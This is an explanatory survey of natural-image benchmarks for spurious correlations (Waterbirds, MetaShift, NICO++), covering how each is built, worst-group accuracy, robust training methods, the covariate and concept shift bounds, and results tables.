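# Natural-image benchmarks of spurious context: MetaShift, NICO++, Spawrious and annotated ImageNet

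## Spurious context, worst-group accuracy and how Waterbirds is built

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as bird species or dog breeds. If the objects of one class mostly appear in one kind of setting, the classifier can score well by recognising the setting instead of the object. Benchmarks of spurious context are image collections used to measure how badly a classifier fails when the setting changes. The best known is Waterbirds, a 2019 set of cut-out birds pasted onto landscape photographs. Later benchmarks mostly avoid pasting. MetaShift and NICO++ use ordinary photographs, and Spawrious uses generated scenes. Others add annotations to ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers commonly pretrain image networks.

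### How a classifier comes to use the background

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives the example of ImageNet pictures labeled "butterfly", most of which also show flowers. Training adjusts a network's weights until its predictions match the labels as often as possible, and it does not distinguish wings from petals, since both predict the label. The resulting network does well on new photographs from the same source, but it may miss a butterfly on a gravel path or label a beetle in a flower bed "butterfly".

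In this example, wing shape is a core feature, meaning a visual feature of the object named by the label. The presence of flowers is a spurious attribute, meaning a property of the image that is correlated with the label in training but does not define it. Context is a broader term that covers everything in the image except the labelled object. A group is the set of all images that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two labels and two attribute values make four groups.

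Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, the study behind the SubpopBench comparison of training methods, put the mechanism into a formula. They treat an image x as a combination of core features x_core and attributes a, and use Bayes' theorem to split the probability of a label y into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{core} \mid y)}{P(x_{core})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{core})}{P(a \mid x_{core})} \cdot P(y)$$

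The first factor measures how strongly the object itself indicates the label. The second measures how much more common the attribute is with that label than it is overall, and the third is how common the label is. A classifier fitted to the training data learns all three. When an image contains flowers, the second factor makes the classifier more likely to predict "butterfly", even on data where flowers and butterflies no longer go together.

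Average accuracy can hide the damage. Suppose a classifier has to tell butterflies from beetles in 2,000 test photographs, with these (invented) results:

| | With flowers | Without flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Butterfly | 882 of 900 correct (98%) | 30 of 50 correct (60%) |
| Beetle | 35 of 50 correct (70%) | 970 of 1,000 correct (97%) |

Overall, the classifier gets 1,917 of 2,000 pictures right, or about 96%. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, here 60%, for butterflies without flowers. This barely lowers the average because the two small groups make up only 100 of the 2,000 pictures. One weakness of worst-group accuracy is that it can depend on very few images. Five more mistakes among those 50 butterflies would lower it to 50%.

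### Building Waterbirds

For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues wanted a dataset in which they controlled the link between object and background. They started from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and a mask for each photograph that marks the bird's pixels.

They first reduced the 200 species to two labels. Seabirds such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and puffins, and waterfowl such as mallards and grebes, became "waterbird", and all other species became "landbird". They then cut each bird out along its mask and pasted it onto a picture from Places, a dataset of scenes. The water backgrounds came from the categories "ocean" and "natural lake", and the land backgrounds from "bamboo forest" and "broadleaf forest". In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and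 95% of the landbirds on land, and the remaining 5% of each on the opposite background.

CUB has many more landbirds than waterbirds, so the 4,795 training images fall into four very unequal groups:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 (22%) | 56 (1%) |
| Landbird | 184 (4%) | 3,498 (73%) |

Kirichenko and colleagues later printed these counts with the two bird names swapped, and so did Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Sagawa's paper identifies the group of 56 as waterbirds on land, and the percentages in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) agree with that.

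The rule "water means waterbird" is right for 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) and wrong for the other 240. To test whether a network has learned something like this rule, Sagawa and colleagues placed each kind of bird equally often on water and on land in the 1,199 validation images, which are used for choosing settings, and the 5,794 test images. This gives the rare combinations enough images for a stable accuracy estimate. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that in a typical application the validation data would be as skewed as the training data, which would make tuning for the worst group noisier. The paper's average accuracy weights the four groups by their shares of the training data, so it reflects performance on the skewed training mixture rather than on the balanced test set.

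With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 (a standard image network with 50 layers) pretrained on ImageNet reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% on the worst group. A rule that used only the background would score 0% on that group, so the network had learned something about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues later built versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of training images, and ordinary training gave worst-group accuracies of 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, all three networks scored about 94% on the worse of the two bird types. The networks could therefore recognise the birds, and their low worst-group accuracies came from how much the background also influenced their answers. *AIM* (2025) notes that both the 95% and the 100% versions are in common use. Their worst-group accuracies differ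 by 35 points, so a Waterbirds score is hard to interpret unless its source names the version.

### The training methods

A fairly small set of training methods turns up on one benchmark after another. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the ordinary kind, which minimizes the average error over all training images and ignores groups. GroupDRO minimizes the error of the group that is doing worst. With ℓ for the loss on one image, θ for the network's weights, n for the number of images and n_g for the number in group g, the two aims are:

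$$\text{ERM:}\ \min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \qquad \text{GroupDRO:}\ \min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

In practice GroupDRO keeps a running weight for every group and raises it while that group's loss is high.

Reweighting makes mistakes on rare classes or groups count for more. Resampling changes which images the network sees, either by drawing the rare ones more often or by discarding images from the large groups until the sizes match. (The terminology is loose, and some papers use "reweighting" for the more frequent drawing too.)

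Two further methods retrain only the network's last layer. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko's team proposed based on the grey-background result, trains a network with ERM, then replaces its last layer with one fitted on a small held-out set with groups of equal size. Classifier retraining (CRT) instead uses the original training data, balanced by class rather than by group.

LISA trains on blends of selected pairs of images, with the labels blended in the same proportion, to weaken the link between label and domain. CORAL is for training data from several environments, such as different places or mixtures of backgrounds. It penalizes differences between environments in the means and covariances of the network's internal features.

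GroupDRO and LISA require group labels for every training image, and DFR requires them only for the held-out set. ERM can be trained without group labels, though choosing among the trained models may require them.

### Complaints against Waterbirds

The most obvious criticism of Waterbirds is that its images are composites. A pasted bird keeps the lighting, sharpness and scale of its original photograph, and a songbird that was perched on a twig may appear in midair over open sea. A network might respond to these oddities in ways that are poor evidence of how it handles real photographs. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) puts photo-realism first among six requirements for a better benchmark, though the unrealistic images it names there are cartoons, sketches and digitally corrupted images, not Waterbirds. Its other requirements include complex backgrounds, several training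 environments and more than one level of difficulty.

Three features of Waterbirds' structure have drawn objections. It has only two classes, so random guessing is right half the time. Its only spurious cue is the background, and each of the two backgrounds is correlated with one label, whereas in the world several settings may be correlated with several classes at once. All four combinations of bird and background also appear in the training data, though one appears only 56 times, so the test never shows a class in a setting that is entirely new for it.

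With default settings, GroupDRO reached only 76.9% worst-group accuracy in the 2019 paper, because the network fitted every training image almost perfectly, leaving almost no loss in any group for the method to reduce. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised accuracy to 84.6%, and an extra correction for small groups raised it to 90.5%. Lynch and colleagues cite this last figure as a sign that the benchmark has little room left for improvement.

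Lynch's team also cite as evidence the work of Idrissi and colleagues, who tested in 2021 how well simply balancing the data works. In Waterbirds, cutting every group down to the size of the smallest leaves 56 images in each, or 224 out of 4,795. Ordinary training (ERM) on such a subset reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy. GroupDRO on the full data scored 87.1% in the same experiments, a difference within the error bars. The gain on Waterbirds came from balancing groups, which requires group labels, although Lynch's team summarise the finding as one about balancing classes. Balancing the two classes by reweighting raised ERM's worst-group accuracy only from 85.5% to 86.1%, and balancing them by discarding landbirds lowered it to 82.4%.

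The 85.5% for plain ERM is perhaps the more awkward result, because the same kind of network had scored 60.0% two years earlier. Idrissi's team tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, every method's worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, averaged over four datasets. A good part of the apparent robustness on these benchmarks therefore seems to come from using group labels to select the model.

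Work from 2026 has not changed the picture much. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, replace the backgrounds of training images with generated ones and train the network to represent the same bird alike on all of them. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, weight each training image by its closeness to a reference set drawn from the rare groups. Their Waterbirds results, from July and October, stand here beside the older ones:

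| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (%) | ERM | GroupDRO | Best other method listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, 2019, widest search | 63.7 | 91.4 | 88.0 (group reweighting) |
| Idrissi and colleagues, 2021 | 85.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 (group subsampling) |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022 | 74.9 | 91.4 | 92.9 (DFR) |
| Yadav and colleagues, July 2026 | 70.8 | 91.6 | 92.5 (their own) |
| Jo and colleagues, October 2026 | 62.6 | 90.6 | 91.0 (KNN-RAD, last-layer retraining after label correction; their own: 90.9) |

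The rows are not independent, since papers in this field often copy baselines from one another (both 2026 papers list LISA at 89.2%, with the same error bar). Still, the best 2022 score is higher than either of the new ones, and Yadav's method beats DFR by 0.2 points, which is smaller than the error bars. The scores in the ERM column vary far more than the specialised methods differ from one another. ERM reached 91.9% on balanced backgrounds, which suggests a rough ceiling. Jo and colleagues point out that Waterbirds contains mislabelled images, so some of the remaining errors may be correct predictions. They also found that a high score guarantees little on messier data, since GroupDRO fell from 90.6% to 72.9% after they flipped 10% of the training labels at random.

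### More realistic, and harder

A successor to Waterbirds should presumably be more realistic and harder, but both terms are vague. Realism may refer to the picture, in which case any unedited photograph is more realistic than a pasted one. It may also refer to the correlation. If a designer selects genuine photographs so that nearly all the dogs are indoors, the link between dogs and sofas is as artificial as the 95% in Waterbirds. Does the correlation in a new benchmark come from how people take and collect pictures, or did someone set it? And would a classifier meet the rare combinations in use?

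A benchmark is usually called "harder" when worst-group accuracy on it is lower. But a low score can come from classes that look alike, too few training images, wrong labels or settings absent in training, and none of these need involve a spurious cue. In 2024, Bell and colleagues proposed a score, K, to estimate roughly how much of the difficulty would remain if the context carried no information about the label. It also matters in practice whether a harder benchmark would change which method people choose, or would only lower the scores without changing the ranking.

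## MetaShift: photographs sorted by the objects that appear together

MetaShift is a collection of 12,868 sets of unedited photographs, each set showing one kind of object in one context, such as cats with sinks or dogs with frisbees. Liang and Zou (2022) built it from Visual Genome, a collection of more than 100,000 photographs with a list of the objects in each. They contributed a way to sort the photographs into these sets and measure how far apart two sets are. Later papers have turned their experiments with the cat and dog photographs into several different tasks, all called MetaShift.

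### From tags to subsets

MetaShift sorts photographs one class at a time. For "cat", Liang and Zou take every photograph tagged with a cat and make a subset for each other tag that appears, so cat(sink) contains all the cat photographs that also show a sink. They discard very small subsets, typically with a cut-off of 25 images.

Most of the tags, 1,702 of them, name objects. Another 37 describe the general setting, such as "indoor", "rainy" or "ocean", and 114 describe attributes such as colour or material. The final collection covers 410 classes, with an average of 31.4 subsets per class and 200.4 images per subset. (MetaShift's *Getting Started* page gives higher numbers for the released data: 17,938 subsets, of which 13,543 have more than 25 images.)

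A photograph belongs to every subset whose tag it carries. A photograph of a dog catching a frisbee on a lawn, for example, is in both dog(frisbee) and dog(grass). The subsets therefore add up to far more images than the source contains, according to MetaShift's *Preview* page. The 12,868 subsets average 200.4 images each, which gives about 2.6 million entries from 113,018 photographs, so the average photograph appears about 23 times. Liang and Zou note that anyone who builds a test from MetaShift must first remove the test images from the training subsets.

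### Overlap and distance

To record which contexts resemble each other, Liang and Zou draw a graph for every class. Each subset is a node, and the link between two subsets X and Y has a weight equal to their overlap coefficient:

$$\text{overlap}(X,Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{\min(|X|,|Y|)}$$

Suppose that 40 cat photographs show a sink, 30 show a faucet, and 24 show both. The overlap between sink and faucet is 24/30 = 0.8. If 120 cat photographs show a sofa and only 2 of them also show a sink, the overlap between sofa and sink is 2/40 = 0.05. Liang and Zou drop links below a threshold such as 0.1, so the sofa and sink subsets would have no direct link.

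Dividing by the size of the smaller set can make the overlap high even when most of the larger set is not shared. If all 30 faucet photographs were among 300 bathroom photographs, the overlap would be 1, although 270 of the bathroom photographs show no faucet.

Overlap also cannot rank pairs of subsets that share no images at all. Cats with sinks and cats with beds may never appear in the same photograph, yet both may overlap with cats with towels, which suggests that they are closer than cats with sinks and cats with boats. To use such indirect links, Liang and Zou apply spectral embedding, which gives each subset a position in space so that strongly linked subsets lie near each other:

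$$\min_X \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert X_i - X_j\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad X^\top \mathbf{1} = 0,\ \ X^\top X = I_K$$

Here A_ij is the overlap between subsets i and j, and X_i is the position of subset i in K dimensions. Without the two constraints, the best solution would put every subset at the same point. The constraints centre the points on the origin and fix how widely they spread along each axis. The coordinates are the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian L = D − A that have the K smallest positive eigenvalues. D is a diagonal matrix holding each subset's total overlap with the others. The distance d between two subsets is the straight-line distance between their positions.

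A graph of three subsets is small enough to solve by hand. Let sink and towel overlap by 0.8, towel and bed by 0.8, and sink and bed by nothing. Then

$$L = 0.8\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0\\ -1 & 2 & -1\\ 0 & -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 0, 0.8 and 2.4, and the eigenvector for 0.8 is (1, 0, −1)/√2. In one dimension, sink is at 0.71, towel at 0 and bed at −0.71. Sink and bed share no photographs, but they now have a distance of 1.41, twice the distance from either one to towel.

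These distances have no natural unit. Under the constraints above, none could exceed √2 (about 1.41), yet Liang and Zou report several between 1.42 and 1.52, so their code presumably scales the coordinates differently. It seems safest to use d only to rank shifts.

### Dogs with shelves

The distances made it possible to test how accuracy falls as the training contexts get farther from the test context. Such a test measures a form of domain generalization, which means classifying images from contexts absent from training. Before choosing contexts, Liang and Zou merged very similar subsets, such as sinks and faucets, using an algorithm that finds densely linked clusters in a graph.

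In the cat-versus-dog version, the training cats always appeared with sofas or beds, and the test images were dogs with shelves. Only the contexts of the training dogs changed, and the training set stayed at 400 images. All methods started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a smaller version of the network used on Waterbirds. They used the default settings of DomainBed, a code library for domain generalization.

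Invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalizes features for which the best final classifier differs between training environments. CDANN trains the network against a second network, which is trained to predict the environment from the features.

| Contexts of training dogs | d to dog(shelf) | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | CORAL | CDANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet, bed | 0.44 | 0.844 | 0.814 | 0.837 | 0.798 | 0.729 |
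| Bench, bike | 1.12 | 0.357 | 0.380 | 0.434 | 0.481 | 0.380 |
| Boat, surfboard | 1.43 | 0.240 | 0.341 | 0.264 | 0.302 | 0.326 |

A fourth training set, dogs with bags and boxes, was at a distance of 0.71, and ERM scored 0.605 with it. The decline is steep, and the specialised methods reduce it only slightly.

The test set has 129 photographs, all of dogs. The scores are therefore the share of dogs that each network recognised, and a program that labelled every photograph "dog" would score 1.0. At the largest distance, ERM recognised 31 dogs and IRM 44. Both labelled most of the dogs "cat", which is consistent with their having learned to associate indoor furniture with cats. But the test cannot show whether IRM was better at telling the animals apart or just more likely to label any photograph "dog".

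The distance d is also harder to interpret than it looks in the table, because it measures only how far the training dogs are from the test dogs and leaves out the cats. In the training set with d = 0.44, beds appear with both animals, so a bed is weak evidence for either. In the set with d = 1.43, the dogs are with boats and surfboards while the cats are on furniture. Some of the fall in accuracy may therefore come from the sharper contrast between the classes in training rather than from the greater distance.

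Liang and Zou repeated the experiment with buses and trucks, elephants and horses, and bowls and cups. ERM had the highest score at the smallest distance in all four tasks. At the largest distance, IRM scored highest on dogs and cups, GroupDRO on trucks and CDANN on horses. ERM's accuracy also varied widely between tasks at nearly the same distance. It recognised 72.9% of the horses at 1.44 but only 24.0% of the dogs at 1.43. When Liang and Zou added eight more animals to the cat-and-dog task, ERM's score fell from 0.762 to 0.265 over the same four training sets, and CDANN was slightly ahead at the largest distance, with 0.304.

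### Cats outdoors and dogs indoors

Liang and Zou's other main experiment is closer to Waterbirds, because all four groups appear in training and only their proportions change. Most of the training cats are indoors, and most of the training dogs are outdoors. The minority groups, outdoor cats and indoor dogs, make up 12%, 6% or 1% of the 1,700 training images (about 204, 102 or 17 images). The test set has 576 images, half of them from the minority groups.

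| Worst-group accuracy | 12% minority | 6% minority | 1% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.715 | 0.701 | 0.562 |
| IRM | 0.729 | 0.715 | 0.528 |
| GroupDRO | 0.701 | 0.715 | 0.576 |
| CORAL | 0.667 | 0.694 | 0.597 |
| CDANN | 0.750 | 0.701 | 0.625 |

ERM's average accuracy fell much less, from 0.840 to 0.759. No method is best at every minority percentage. CDANN leads at 12% and 1% but only equals ERM at 6%, and IRM drops below ERM when the minority is rarest. These margins correspond to small numbers of photographs. All of the scores are multiples of 1/144, so each of the four test groups evidently has 144 images, and CDANN's lead over ERM at 1% is nine images.

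Liang and Zou note in an appendix that the ERM row uses DomainBed's version of ERM, which up-samples minority domains and is therefore partly a resampling method. They kept this version for consistency with other work. Ordinary ERM would probably have done worse on the minority groups, so the table may understate how much the other methods improve on it.

The differences were larger with ten animal classes instead of two. At a 1% minority, ERM reached 0.339 on the worst cat or dog group, compared with 0.567 for CDANN and 0.520 for GroupDRO. In a repeat with photographs from COCO, another large set with object labels, CORAL ranked first at minority shares of 13% and 1%, and ERM ranked first at the shares in between. This repeat is weaker confirmation than it may appear, because all of Visual Genome's photographs are also in COCO.

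Liang and Zou also used the tags to trace which training photographs helped or hurt performance on which test photographs. They trained one network on 26 subsets of cats and dogs, with 50 images from each, and measured the change in error on each evaluation subset after every update. They then used a regression to estimate how much each training subset had contributed. Indoor cats and indoor dogs interfered with each other, since the network could not use the room to separate them. Yet indoor dogs, such as dog(sheet), helped most on a subset of dogs photographed with other animals, even though those photographs were mostly taken outdoors. Outdoor dogs, such as dog(truck), helped less. Liang and Zou suggest that the conflict between indoor cats and indoor dogs may force the network to learn features that generalize. That would fit the Waterbirds results, where training on balanced backgrounds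 removed most of the problem, but the evidence is a set of regression coefficients from one pair of classes.

### Several tasks with one name

A paper that reports a result "on MetaShift" may be using any of several tasks. Yang and colleagues chose the indoor/outdoor task for SubpopBench, but with a different mixture. They started from the version that Liang and Zou's code calls "unmixed". According to MetaShift's documentation, the released training folder for this version has only indoor cats and outdoor dogs, and the test folder has only outdoor cats and indoor dogs. But SubpopBench's training set contains all four groups, and the smallest has 196 images (8.6%). Its training, validation and test sets are 65%, 10% and 25% of the total, so Yang's team seem to have pooled the folders and divided them again at random. If so, the smallest test group has only about 75 photographs, and a single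 photograph can change worst-group accuracy by more than a percentage point.

*LADDER* (2024), a method for finding and correcting systematic errors in image classifiers, also uses the unmixed indoor/outdoor version. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) uses exactly the same splits as Yang, so its scores can be compared with SubpopBench's.

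Another group of papers builds on the test that uses dogs with shelves. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), including Liang and Zou, introduced LISA in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*. They fixed the original test's most obvious defect by adding cats with shelves, which gave 235 cats and 306 dogs. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) keeps all four sets of training dogs, from those with cabinets and beds to those with boats and surfboards. *HSFM* (2026) and Yadav and colleagues (2026) use only the training dogs with benches and bikes, and report identical counts.

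| Task | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Object contexts, Liang and Zou | 400: cats with sofas or beds, dogs in one of four pairs of contexts | 129 dogs with shelves |
| Object contexts, *HSFM* and Yadav and colleagues | 1,123: cats with sofas (231) or beds (380), dogs with benches (145) or bikes (367) | 201 cats and 259 dogs with shelves |
| Indoor/outdoor, Liang and Zou | 1,700: minority groups 12%, 6% or 1% | 576, balanced |
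| Indoor/outdoor, Yang and colleagues and To and colleagues | 2,276: smallest group 196 (8.6%) | 874 |

*$A^2$* (2026), a study of how well networks of different sizes locate objects, adds its own task with eight animal classes. It splits each animal's contexts evenly between training and test. Elephants, for instance, appear with people, rope, walls and trees in training, and with water, umbrellas, cameras and dirt in the test.

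In the indoor/outdoor tasks, some training images contradict the rule that indoor animals are cats, and GroupDRO or resampling can give those images more weight. The 2026 object-context task has no such images. None of its training cats are in the bench or bike groups, and none of its training dogs are in the sofa or bed groups, so balancing the four groups doesn't remove the link between furniture and cats. In Yang's framework, this is attribute generalization, where some combinations of label and attribute appear only in the test data. Worst-group accuracy is then the accuracy on whichever animal the network recognises less often.

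The validation set for this task has 81 images, 34 of cats and 47 of dogs, all with shelves. Classifying one cat image differently changes the validation accuracy for cats by about three percentage points, so the set is unreliable for choosing settings. Using it also means choosing settings with images from the context that is supposed to be new.

### How realistic the photographs and correlations are

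MetaShift's unedited photographs are clearly more realistic than the composites in Waterbirds, but the realism of its correlations is more mixed. Liang and Zou describe the association of cats with indoor scenes and dogs with outdoor ones as natural, but they set its strength by fixing the minority share at 12%, 6% or 1%. There is also little reason to expect a real dataset in which every dog is with a boat or a surfboard. Liang and Zou chose those contexts because they were far from the shelf context. SubpopBench's version may come closest to a correlation that nobody set, if it simply pools the available photographs.

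An object tag also describes context only loosely. An image gets the same "shelf" tag whether the shelf fills the picture or takes up one corner. In Waterbirds the background always surrounds the bird, so the strength of the cue varies less from image to image.

The tags are also incomplete. An annotator may tag the bench in a photograph but not the shelf behind it, so an image with a shelf can enter a training set meant to have none. Liang and Zou reply that such noise makes the data more realistic, since people rarely collect dog photographs that are all indoors but may well collect a set that is 80% indoors. This is a reasonable defence of noise in the training data but not in the test set, where an indoor cat tagged as an outdoor one counts towards the wrong group's accuracy. In groups of roughly 75 or 144 images, a few such errors could reverse the ranking of two methods.

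MetaShift also has labelling errors. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) left it out of *SwordBench*, a comparison of ways to remove a concept from a network's internal representation of an image, after finding that some cats and dogs were mislabelled and some contexts were missing. They kept Waterbirds in the comparison. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not account for mislabelled classes or attributes. Liang and Zou warn of biases inherited from Visual Genome, such as a shortage of women with snowboards and annotators' tendency to label people as male when their gender was unclear. These biases probably matter little for cats and dogs, but they would matter for a task about people.

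The indoor/outdoor task appears no harder than Waterbirds. In SubpopBench, ERM reached 82.1% worst-group accuracy on MetaShift and 69.1% on Waterbirds when no group labels were available. Yang's team list spurious correlation as MetaShift's only difficulty, whereas Waterbirds also has unequal classes and unequal backgrounds. Selecting models by overall validation accuracy instead of worst-group test accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points on MetaShift and 18.6 on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender. The dogs with shelves are much harder for ERM at the larger distances, but that task combines a misleading cue with contexts that were absent from the training images of both animals.

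## NICO++: photographs collected by category and context

MetaShift sorts photographs by tags that annotators had already given them, whereas NICO and NICO++ start with chosen contexts and then collect photographs to fit them. NICO, which Yue He, Zheyan Shen and Peng Cui published in 2021, has 19 classes with nine or ten contexts each, for a total of 188 sets of photographs. The contexts differ from class to class, so a researcher cannot hold back one of them, such as grass, for every class at once, which standard tests of domain generalization require. *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) gave all classes a shared list of contexts and enlarged the collection to 232,400 photographs.

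### Eighty categories and their contexts

NICO++ has 80 categories: 40 animals, 12 plants, 14 vehicles and 14 other objects, such as chairs and umbrellas. All categories share ten contexts: water, grass, sand, rock, autumn, winter, indoor, outdoor, dim and dark. Each shared context covers several related settings, so "water" includes swimming, pools and rivers. Each category also has ten contexts of its own, which for cars include "on track", "in gas station" and "across bridge".

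Some of the category-specific contexts describe the object rather than its surroundings. The contexts for flowers include "rose", "peony" and "carnation", those for lions include "lioness", and those for shrimps include "lobster". If a network trained on peonies fails on roses, that doesn't show that it relied on the background. The common contexts have less of this problem, but they overlap (a dog on grass is normally outdoors), and dim light changes how the object looks as well as its surroundings.

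Zhang's team searched for images using more than 32,000 combinations of a category name and a context phrase, such as "dog sitting on grass". They downloaded over a million images, many of them irrelevant. Two annotators checked each image, and the team kept only those that both accepted, about 23%. This double check is a clear advantage over MetaShift, where a single missing tag can put a photograph in the wrong set. But search engines probably favour pictures in which the context is obvious, and the size of each set depends on what the searches returned, so it doesn't measure how often people photograph a category in that context.

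The common contexts hold about 164,000 of the photographs, an average of 205 for each of the 800 combinations of category and context, but the sizes are uneven. The published table lists 886 dogs in water and 861 cows on grass. It lists exactly 50 images for about 100 combinations, including penguins indoors and bananas in winter, and no combination has fewer. These 50s seem to be a minimum value rather than actual counts. Yadav and colleagues, who used the fox and wolf photographs in 2026, list 325 wolves outdoors where the table lists 50, although their other eleven counts match it.

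### Covariate shift and concept shift

Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure whether one dataset tests generalization better than another. They divided the difference between training and test data into covariate shift, which is how much the images themselves differ, and concept shift, which is how often the same image would get different labels in the two sets.

Let L_D(h₁, h₂) be the average loss between the answers of two classifiers on images from a dataset D. With the simplest loss, which counts 1 for each disagreement and 0 otherwise, this is the share of images on which they disagree. Covariate shift is then

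$$M_{cov} = \sup_{h_1, h_2}\, \lvert L_{train}(h_1,h_2) - L_{test}(h_1,h_2) \rvert$$

where "sup" means the largest value over all pairs of classifiers in some family, such as all networks of one design. If the training and test images are alike, any two classifiers disagree about equally often on both, and M_cov is near 0. If some pair agrees on every training image and disagrees on every test image, M_cov is 1. When the family contains every possible function, any two sets of images that do not overlap have an M_cov of 1.

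Concept shift compares the labelling rule of the training data, f_train, with that of the test data, f_test:

$$M_{cpt}^{min} = \min\{L_{train}(f_{train},f_{test}),\ L_{test}(f_{train},f_{test})\}$$

$$M_{cpt}^{max} = \max\{L_{train}(f_{train},f_{test}),\ L_{test}(f_{train},f_{test})\}$$

There are two versions because the rules may conflict on images that are common in one dataset and rare in the other.

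Zhang's team used these quantities to bound the test error ε_test of any classifier h from above and from below, given its training error ε_train:

$$\varepsilon_{test}(h) \le \varepsilon_{train}(h) + M_{cov} + M_{cpt}^{min}$$

$$\varepsilon_{test}(h) \ge M_{cpt}^{max} - M_{cov} - \varepsilon_{train}(h)$$

Both bounds assume that the family of classifiers contains the two labelling rules, and that the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality.

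The lower bound holds because h must disagree with at least one of the two rules wherever they disagree about a test image. Its test error is therefore at least L_test(f_train, f_test) − L_test(f_train, h), where the subtracted term is how often h departs from the training rule on test images. By the definition of M_cov, this term is at most ε_train(h) + M_cov. Substituting that value gives the bound with L_test, and the same steps on the training images give the bound with L_train. The bound stated above is the larger of the two.

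### Putting the estimates into the bounds

Zhang and colleagues estimated the three quantities for NICO++ and five older datasets. PACS and DomainNet mix photographs with pictures in other styles, and MNIST-M has digits blended with patches of photographs. VLCS and Office-Home are object datasets with four domains each. The last two columns below give the bounds for a classifier with no training error.

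| | M_cov | M_cpt (min) | M_cpt (max) | Lowest possible test error | Highest possible test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 | 0.537 | 0.212 | 0.759 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.612 | 0.310 | 0.549 |
| VLCS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 0.523 | 0.267 | 0.559 |
| Office-Home | 0.238 | 0.353 | 0.505 | 0.267 | 0.591 |
| MNIST-M | 0.225 | 0.243 | 0.449 | 0.224 | 0.468 |
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152 | 0.192 | no floor | 0.490 |

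For DomainNet, the lower bound on test error is 0.612 − 0.302 = 0.310. Taken at face value, this means any classifier that fits the training data perfectly must misclassify at least 31% of the test images. With a training error of 5%, the minimum would be 26%. For NICO++, the same calculation gives 0.192 − 0.338 = −0.146. An error rate cannot be negative, so the bound places no limit on how low the test error can be.

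This shows only that one argument puts no limit on accuracy. It does not show that a low error is attainable on NICO++, since the upper bound would allow a perfectly trained network to get 49% of the test images wrong. It also does not show that NICO++ is the best benchmark for separating good methods from bad ones. The bounds for PACS are further apart, at 0.212 and 0.759.

The floor for DomainNet is also doubtful because of how Zhang's team obtained the numbers. Nobody can write down the true labelling rules, so the team trained one network on the source domains and another on the target domains, and tested each on both. If a network trained on photographs mislabels a sketch of a dog, this method counts the mistake as concept shift, even though the meaning of "dog" has not changed. Much of DomainNet's 0.612 is therefore probably ordinary failure to generalize. The benchmark is supposed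 to measure that failure, so using it as a reason why methods must fail is close to circular. By the same reasoning, the low figure for NICO++ mostly means that networks trained on some of its contexts do fairly well on others.

The estimate of M_cov, by contrast, may be too low. M_cov is defined by the pair of classifiers with the largest difference, and training two networks finds a large difference but not necessarily the largest. The true value could be much higher, especially for photographs and sketches, which hardly overlap. A higher M_cov lowers the floor, and could remove it for DomainNet as well. The experiments were also small. They used two source and two target domains picked at random, five categories at a time and 20 passes through the data, mostly with a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. The comparison still supports the more modest conclusion that, by the same rough measure,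 a change of background in NICO++ alters the images about as much as a change of style does in PACS.

### Accuracy in new contexts

For the main experiment, Zhang's team trained networks on six of the common contexts and tested them on the other four, with all 80 categories in both sets. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The two best-performing methods, SWAD and EoA, both average a network's weights over many training steps. For comparison, the team also trained a network on 70% of the images from the target contexts and tested it on another 20%.

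| Contexts in the test | Plain training | GroupDRO | CORAL | Best method | Trained on target contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand, winter, outdoor, dark | 77.50 | 77.61 | 79.09 | 79.54 (SWAD) | 85.55 |
| Autumn, winter, dark, dim | 79.20 | 79.17 | 80.67 | 80.76 (EoA) | 86.29 |
| Rock, indoor, outdoor, dim | 72.79 | 73.04 | 74.15 | 74.39 (EoA) | 82.72 |

These are percentages of all test images. In the first row, plain training (ERM on all the training images) gets about 77.5% right, and training on the target contexts gets about 85.5%. The best method closes two points of that eight-point gap. GroupDRO makes almost no difference, as expected, because it evens out the losses across the training contexts and none of those contexts is in the test. IRM did much worse than plain training in the same experiment, at 68.3%.

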